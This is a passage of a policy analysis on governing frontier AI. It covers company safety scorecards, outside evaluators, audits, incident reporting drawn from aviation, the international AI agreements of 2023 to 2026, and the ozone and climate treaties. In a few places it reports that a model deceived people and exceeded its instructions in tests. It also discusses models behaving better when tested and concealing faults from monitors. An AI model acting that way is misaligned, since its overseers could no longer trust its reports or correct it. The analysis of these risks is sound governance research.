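The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private safety information with the government.

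These scores could be too low or too high. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and most of the promises did not require companies to publish any. Some companies hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect. But 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they had no models that made either. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies would have advertised that anyway.

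The record on the 2024 Seoul commitments is similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety framework they had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

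The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, three of which are shown in the table. "Existential safety" mainly covers a company's plans and research for keeping much more capable AI under control.

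| Company | Overall grade (4.3 is the maximum) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
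| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on judgement, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That measures a company's politics more than its conduct. The order at the top is probably sound, though, because Wang and colleagues put the same three companies first with a different method. Companies that publish a lot have an advantage in both studies, which relied heavily on public documents.

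Mistral, a French company, came last even though the EU has the most demanding AI law. But the experts finished gathering evidence two months before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for these models. The grade therefore reflects the law before it could be enforced and cannot show what enforcement would do.

The institute hopes that bad grades will embarrass companies into improving, but there is little sign of this so far. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States had given it another reason to publish one. Participation is also voluntary, and four of the nine companies did not return the institute's survey, including xAI, which had always returned it before. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached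 a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator tests the model itself and can therefore contradict the developer's account of it. The American government obtained this kind of access to GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its abilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

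The developer decides which version of a model evaluators see, for how long and with which tools. An evaluator who gets a model shortly before release learns little about how the company's staff have been using it, perhaps for months. A model may also behave better when it recognises it is being tested. Evaluators who need the developer's business have a reason to be lenient, so the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and commercial ties to the people who test their models.

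Access also does not give an evaluator any power over the release. Governments can exercise that power, as the United States did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its launch. The department acted under export controls and cited national security. Such an order can stop a model quickly, but export controls do not give developers a safety standard to prepare for.

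### Independent audits

An auditor examines the company as well as its models. With enough access, an auditor can read internal test results, interview staff and check whether the people responsible for safety had a say in a release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes audits of whether a company follows its own framework and treats the framework's quality as a separate matter. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

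This separation is practical because an auditor can often establish what a company did more easily than whether it was enough. It also creates the main weakness of these audits, which is that almost any conduct complies with a framework that promises only "appropriate" measures. Stelling and colleagues found many such commitments, and even an auditor with full access to the company cannot make them precise.

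The other weakness is that a company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. The White House accord has both weaknesses, because each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Once Illinois's compulsory audits begin, a company will at least no longer be able to avoid criticism by not hiring an auditor.

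### Inspections with penalties

A government inspector can enter a workplace unannounced, order the employer to fix a hazard and impose a fine. It is usually hard to measure whether this helps, because inspectors tend to visit places that have just had an accident. These places have more injuries than others, and their injury numbers tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

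Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' logs, because inspectors often make employers keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit.

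Annual injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The larger fall in cost may mean the remaining injuries were less serious. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period in the study. Levine (2012) estimated in testimony to Congress that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that saving came from indirect costs such as lost production, which he estimated using an insurer's survey of executives.

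The inspections did no detectable damage to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Employment was 2.7 percent higher at inspected firms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 percent lower to 5.8 percent higher. The study is therefore good evidence against a large loss of jobs, but it is less conclusive about sales, where the interval runs from 8.4 percent lower to 8.8 percent higher.

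Random selection makes this study stronger than the one on Responsible Care, whose members chose to join. It still does not prove that the penalties caused the improvement. Levine notes that employers may have improved because an inspector found a violation, gave them useful information or simply made them think about safety. The study also covered only single-site small companies in one state agency's jurisdiction, and it did not measure any effect that the threat of inspection had on firms that were never inspected.

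Both studies suggest that checks work better when outsiders carry them out and can act on the results. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on his research, lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the features of successful programmes. AI would be harder to inspect than a factory. Factory inspectors can recognise known hazards, such as an unguarded saw, and injuries happen often enough for researchers to see whether inspections reduce them. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for frontier models, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether inspections prevent them. Inspectors could begin with what is easier to observe, such as whether a company secured its model weights or ran the tests it claimed to have run.

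### How aviation learns from incidents

Checks catch companies that break existing rules, while incidents can reveal dangers the rules don't cover. To close such a gap, someone has to report the incident, someone has to investigate it, and a regulator has to change the rule for everyone who faces the same danger. Commercial aviation is the usual model for this process, and a crash in 1974 shows why each step matters.

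In December of that year, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but airlines had no common system for warning one another.

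The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules, and the board is free to criticise them because it is independent of the FAA and cannot make rules itself. The FAA clarified its procedures for controllers and pilots and required large airliners to carry alarms that sound when the ground is too close. In 1976 it set up a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Pilots therefore have good reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. Kasirzadeh's proposal for a confidential database of AI near misses follows the same logic.

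AI laws so far cover mainly the reporting step, with deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In three days a company can usually say what happened and whether the danger continues, but it will seldom know why it happened. Fifteen days allow time for a first explanation but delay the warning to other developers with similar models. A short early notice followed by a full report would provide both the warning and the explanation. Both deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could take two months to notice one and still report it on time.

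The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition for loss of control requires a death or injury. If aviation had used a similar definition in 1974, United would not have had to report its near miss.

### An AI incident in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and published an account of it. At about the same time, early tests suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events as reasons to tighten the company's safeguards. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments better, do more alignment research and expand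 its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The company went from incident to new safeguards within weeks, much faster than most regulators could act. But it is hard to say how much the incident contributed, because the worrying test result was also a reason to add safeguards. OpenAI also did most of the work itself. No independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board investigates AI incidents, and other developers had no duty to adopt OpenAI's new safeguards.

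In the autumn some of the missing steps began to appear, and a lesson from one company began to spread to others, though only through promises. The September accord calls for its six signatories to keep their models from hacking into other systems. In October the administration's AI task force told an official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems) and how it responds to and discloses incidents.

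### When the first large failure may be the last

Aircraft crash one at a time, and everyone who flies afterwards benefits from the investigation. If MIRI's researchers are right to expect extinction from AI, no one would survive the first large failure to write a better rule.

Supporters of gradual rules reply that large failures usually follow smaller ones. Six weeks before the TWA crash, the United crew narrowly avoided almost the same accident. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison, because the industry must learn mainly from events less serious than meltdowns. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox cite, judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. AI has already produced warnings too. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions in OpenAI's tests, before the public had access to it.

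The value of these warnings depends on whether weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Unlike a reactor, a deceptive model might learn to hide its faults. If developers train away every fault they can see, the model could be left with only the faults they cannot see. Reports of near misses would then fall whether models were becoming safer or just better at concealment, and a regulator could not tell which from the number of reports. The Future of Life Institute's index includes its experts' warning that "detection is not prevention", a related concern about relying on methods that monitor or interpret a model's reasoning.

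Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. A reporting system can work with much smaller events than the public scare Alexander has in mind, because only the people who write the rules need to notice them. But the state laws are mostly triggered by injury or death, and the objection is strongest against them. It is weaker against a system in which developers must report signs of deception in tests and someone outside the company can hold the model back. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 off the market because of this kind of evidence, but neither California's law nor New York's would have prevented its release.

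## The international AI agreements made so far

A government's laws reach only some developers, but a frontier model can do damage far from where it was built. Governments have been trying to agree on common rules since 2023, and nearly all the results are declarations or voluntary codes. The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty that sets duties on AI risks, and no agreement gives anyone the right to inspect a developer.

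| Date | Agreement or body | Who joined | What they agreed to | Binding or checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7 countries and the EU | Guidance for developers on testing, security and research | Voluntary; companies can report on themselves |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together | Neither |
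| May 2024 | Seoul summit texts | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies at first | States: to work on shared risk thresholds. Companies: to publish safety frameworks | Neither, apart from outsiders' scorecards |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | First signers included the United States, Britain and the EU | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force; members report to one another |
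| November 2024 | Network of national AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | To develop and compare testing methods | Neither |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | Broad aims for inclusive and sustainable AI | Neither |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Created by the UN General Assembly | Regular scientific reports and meetings of governments | No power over states or companies |
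| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary initiatives on trustworthy AI and access to it | Neither |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China | To found an organisation based in Shanghai | A founding agreement, without safety standards for developers |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | To ask for mandatory testing and explore a new international institution | Neither |
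| November 2026 | Paris declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of information | Neither |
| November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by a summit in Barbados | To invest in AI capacity in poorer countries | Neither |

### The Hiroshima code and the four summits

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote the Hiroshima code under Japan's presidency. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, the code's advice to developers includes testing for biological threats, investing in cybersecurity and checking whether models can copy themselves. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, said the G7 built the code largely on promises that companies had made to the Biden administration months earlier. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now collects companies' own accounts of how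 they follow the code, but nobody audits these accounts.

At Bletchley a few days later, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit also gave companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and led to a panel that wrote an International AI Safety Report.

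At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made their commitments on safety frameworks, and ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit. These would have replaced the thresholds each company chooses for itself.

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and made it mostly about investment. Organisations that wanted to discuss security threats and safety frameworks held their sessions in hotels around Paris. Britain refused to sign the closing statement because it found the text unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The United States also refused, which observers attributed partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

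The United States and China again both signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later. It was easy to sign because it relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitment on frontier risks.

Kraus considers the Trump administration the main reason that democracies lost interest in AI safety in 2025, but he points out that France changed its position earlier. It had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, and about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. In the autumn of 2026 France was again among the governments pressing hardest for international rules. A declaration without legal force gives little protection against such reversals.

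### The convention and the permanent bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention contains no capability thresholds and no tests that a model must pass before release. It does not cover activities that protect national security. Each state can apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks from their AI in another way. The United States was one of the first signers, but Kraus notes that it had sought exemptions for private companies.

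A state that signs the convention is not bound by its duties until it ratifies it. The convention enters into force only after five signers have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It is the most binding AI agreement, but it was still not in force a year after the first signatures, and companies released several generations of models in that time.

The network of national testing institutes has no legal force either, but it does more technical work. The United States launched it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names, and the American institute also took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The members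 compare testing methods so that one country can interpret another's results, but they cannot block the release of a model that does badly.

The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, may inform policy but has no mandate to prescribe it. The dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

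China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Its aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and equitable" and sharing the gains with developing countries. Such agreements normally bind members to rules about running the organisation. This one would affect frontier developers only if the organisation later adopted standards and its members enforced them.

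### The Call for Control and the Security Council

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron urged the group to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an international forum where countries could draw up guardrails, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. A week earlier, the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Macron was glad that American officials saw the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

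The leaders of Norway and Finland launched a broader appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It has 22 signatures, including those of the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

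The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders who signed the Call did not promise to pass any law.

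Two days later, France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

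Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, along with fast incident reports and secure channels for warning governments about vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Applied strictly, that principle would put the burden of proof on developers, including his own company.

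Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that affect global security.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the fourth speaker and the one most worried about alarm, warned against letting fear-based narratives drive decisions about AI. But he agreed with the more alarmed speakers at least on incident reporting, and asked for stronger disclosure standards, including mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did.

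The governments were further apart. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Six days later, President Trump signed the White House accord with six companies. His administration therefore accepts some safety checks on developers, as long as they are voluntary and American.

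China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He also encouraged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's approach. He objected to a group of rivals making the rules, whereas Kratsios objected to any new global rules.

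Russia's representative said that states should set national controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service). The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council looks unlikely to set binding rules.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the AI companies that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia.

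### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted the signing of a new text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as a "call", while other governments describe it as a "declaration". Published lists of signers differ because the text stayed open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies and four civil-society signers on 9 November, the last group including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

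The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It does not list the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control are listed.

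In the first of the declaration's three commitments, the signers agree to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signers also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could let outsiders compare companies on test results as well as on policy documents. But the declaration sets no dates for these steps, and a company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

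The second commitment, on accountability, starts with the firmest words in the document. Signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with national authorities overseeing them and independent third parties evaluating them. However, the promise covers only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a company in a country with no such standard for frontier models has nothing to comply with. The largest companies on the list are American, and California's law leaves each developer to write its own framework.

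Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets no outsider test its models could argue that it is following its existing practice. In the Call, signed seven weeks earlier, governments had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access for evaluators. The companies did not sign the Call, which probably explains some of the difference.

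The most concrete promise, which is not qualified by "where appropriate", is to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a similar ability, which leading developers have now promised voluntarily. The promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes copies of a model run by people who have downloaded or stolen its weights. The declaration also gives "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of these mechanisms, so a developer might satisfy it without being able to turn everything off.

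On several other points, the signers only "acknowledge" or "recognize" a risk or a need. Developers acknowledge the risk from people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they do not promise to prevent it. They recognize the importance of monitoring new abilities as they emerge and of protecting internal researchers who report problems. Governments recognize the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

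The third commitment is to share information and set up early warning systems. Its scope is usefully broad, covering "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. California's narrower definition would miss many such signals. But the signers only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not agreed on what counts as an incident, who should receive the report or how quickly. Governments do firmly commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation.

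According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. The complaint is correct about enforcement, since the declaration has no deadlines, penalties, body to check compliance or level of risk at which a developer must stop. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits the word, but this makes little practical difference because none of the three commitments creates a way to verify anything.

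Two of the signers made a smaller agreement three days later. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries plan to share good testing practices and knowledge of the risks of advanced AI. They state that the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

### The Bridgetown deadline and the two leading powers

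Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown later in November. When it closed on the 23rd, Guterres urged UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks and to set up independent, credible oversight. He also wanted countries to be open about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

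Guterres set the deadline himself, and no government is bound by it. He can propose a framework, but only the member states can adopt one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. The UN dialogue in May 2027 and Britain's G20 presidency that year give governments two chances to make progress before the end of 2027.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is largely about access. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Fu had made a similar point in New York. Poorer countries may be reluctant to join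 a safety agreement that offers them only restrictions, particularly when China's new organisation promises them a share of the benefits.

The one notable agreement on AI risk between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva earlier that year. The agreement is narrow, and neither side can verify that the other is keeping it. It concerns military use of AI, so it does not limit what frontier developers train or release. But it shows that the two governments can agree on a specific danger while competing in other areas, and Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons depends on their ability to do so.

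### Whether the texts have grown firmer

The Paris declaration of 2026 is a large advance on the Paris summit of February 2025, where the hosts dropped safety from the programme. Its progress over the texts of 2023 and 2024 is smaller and uneven.

The new Paris declaration would make its members change more than the Bletchley declaration did. At Bletchley, states agreed to study the risks together, while in Paris they agreed to publish evaluation results and protect whistleblowers. But the Paris declaration has only nine member countries, compared with 28 for Bletchley, and lacks the two leading AI powers, which both joined at Bletchley. Governments regained broad membership in the New Delhi declaration by dropping most of the content.

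The companies' promises show a similar trade-off. The Seoul commitments set a date for publishing frameworks and ruled out models that exceeded a company's own risk thresholds. The Paris declaration does neither, but it adds the shutdown mechanisms, covers training and internal use more explicitly, and contains more on incidents. Its qualifiers weaken it, as they did the Seoul text, which let companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Fewer companies signed the Paris declaration, and the signatories do not include Google, Meta, Amazon or the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul.

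No international agreement since the Council of Europe's 2024 convention has created new legal duties concerning AI risk. The largest gain since leaders met at Bletchley in 2023 has been new institutions, namely the testing network, the UN panel and the global dialogue. They can help governments agree on what a dangerous model is and how to test for one, but they need a developer's cooperation to find out whether it kept its promise.

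## How weak agreements grow stronger, and how often they work

Governments have sometimes turned a weak agreement into a strong one. They usually start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves firm limits to later additions called protocols. States that disagree about limits can still agree to share research and keep meeting, and can negotiate limits again when the evidence or the politics changes.

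Strengthening a weak agreement can take a long time. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003, but its members did not adopt the first protocol, on illicit trade, until 2012. The protocol came into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which also warns that treaty talks can fail or produce an unworkable agreement. Governments tightened the ozone treaties much faster, while the climate treaties are still weak after more than thirty years.

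### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Eleven years later governments still could not agree on cuts, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 only asked its members to cooperate on research and exchange information. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first limits. Its members have tightened it several times since.

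The table gives the limits for industrialised countries. The CFC cuts are relative to 1986 consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports.

| Step | CFCs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (1985) | No cuts | Research and exchange of information |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% from 1998 | Freeze on halons (gases for fighting fires) from 1992 |
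| London (1990) | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | End dates for halons and two solvents; a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 75% cut by 1994, 100% by 1996 | Halons to end by 1994; HCFCs, a temporary substitute for CFCs, by 2030 |
| Montreal (1997) and Beijing (1999) | No change | The pesticide methyl bromide to end by 2005; trade licences; limits on HCFC production |
| Kigali (2016) | Already ended | 85% cut by 2036 in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

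The protocol's rules made its limits easier to tighten. A large majority of members can vote for an "adjustment" that cuts a chemical the protocol already covers, and the adjustment binds every member without a new round of ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state has to ratify. In 1992 the members used an adjustment to move the phase-out of CFCs forward by four years.

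Other provisions encouraged countries to join. From 1990 members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and they later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Developing countries that used only small amounts of CFCs could delay each cut by ten years. The fund that members created in London pays these countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and has spent more than $4 billion.

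Countries have phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances they used in 1990. Atmospheric measurements confirm most of this reduction. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, fell by roughly 80 percent between the late 1980s and 2012. They then rose by about a quarter, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were making the gas illegally. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state only around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

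Some of the cuts in CFCs would have happened without a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the protocol required it, and by more than it required, because cutting was in their own interest. Their argument is much stronger for the first cuts than for the complete phase-out, which covered uses where CFCs were harder to replace and countries that had planned to use more of them.

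Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The "ozone hole" brought public attention to the talks, but its effect on the 1987 protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later played down its effect because nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused the hole. Research flights produced strong evidence that they did just as the talks were ending. The discovery probably had more influence on later decisions. In March 1988 an international scientific panel blamed CFCs and reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. Two years later, the protocol's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

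Substitutes made that decision affordable, though few were ready when governments signed the protocol. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The protocol created that market, and the large chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements. Regulation thus gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which in turn made further regulation easier. A government that had waited for substitutes before regulating might have waited a long time.

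### The climate treaties

Governments followed the same plan for climate change. The UN climate convention of 1992 gave industrialised countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues point out in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that the convention's main obligations were to report and to take part in reviews.

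The first protocol, which governments agreed in Kyoto in 1997, set binding limits for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 percent, in the next period. But it could avoid this penalty by leaving the protocol, as Canada did in 2011, or by refusing a target for the next period. Governments agreed on that second round of targets in 2012. It covered fewer countries and came into force on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

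The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own climate target instead of negotiating it with other governments. Countries report on their progress and are supposed to submit a more ambitious target every five years. Nearly every country joined, but there is no penalty for missing a target, and the United States has left twice.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Since 2015, projected warming this century has fallen from more than 3°C to somewhat less than 3°C under current policies. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of that drop, and nobody knows how much the Paris Agreement contributed.

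The two cases began with similar texts, so the framework method cannot explain why they ended so differently. A few companies made CFCs for a limited set of products, and they could switch to other chemicals. In the 1990s almost every industry burned fossil fuels, and the alternatives were expensive. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty also risked losing trade, whereas those outside Kyoto could sell their goods as before.

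### What high compliance can hide

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol's first round met its target. Some bought credits from abroad to do so, and the former communist countries met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of how much the treaty changed.

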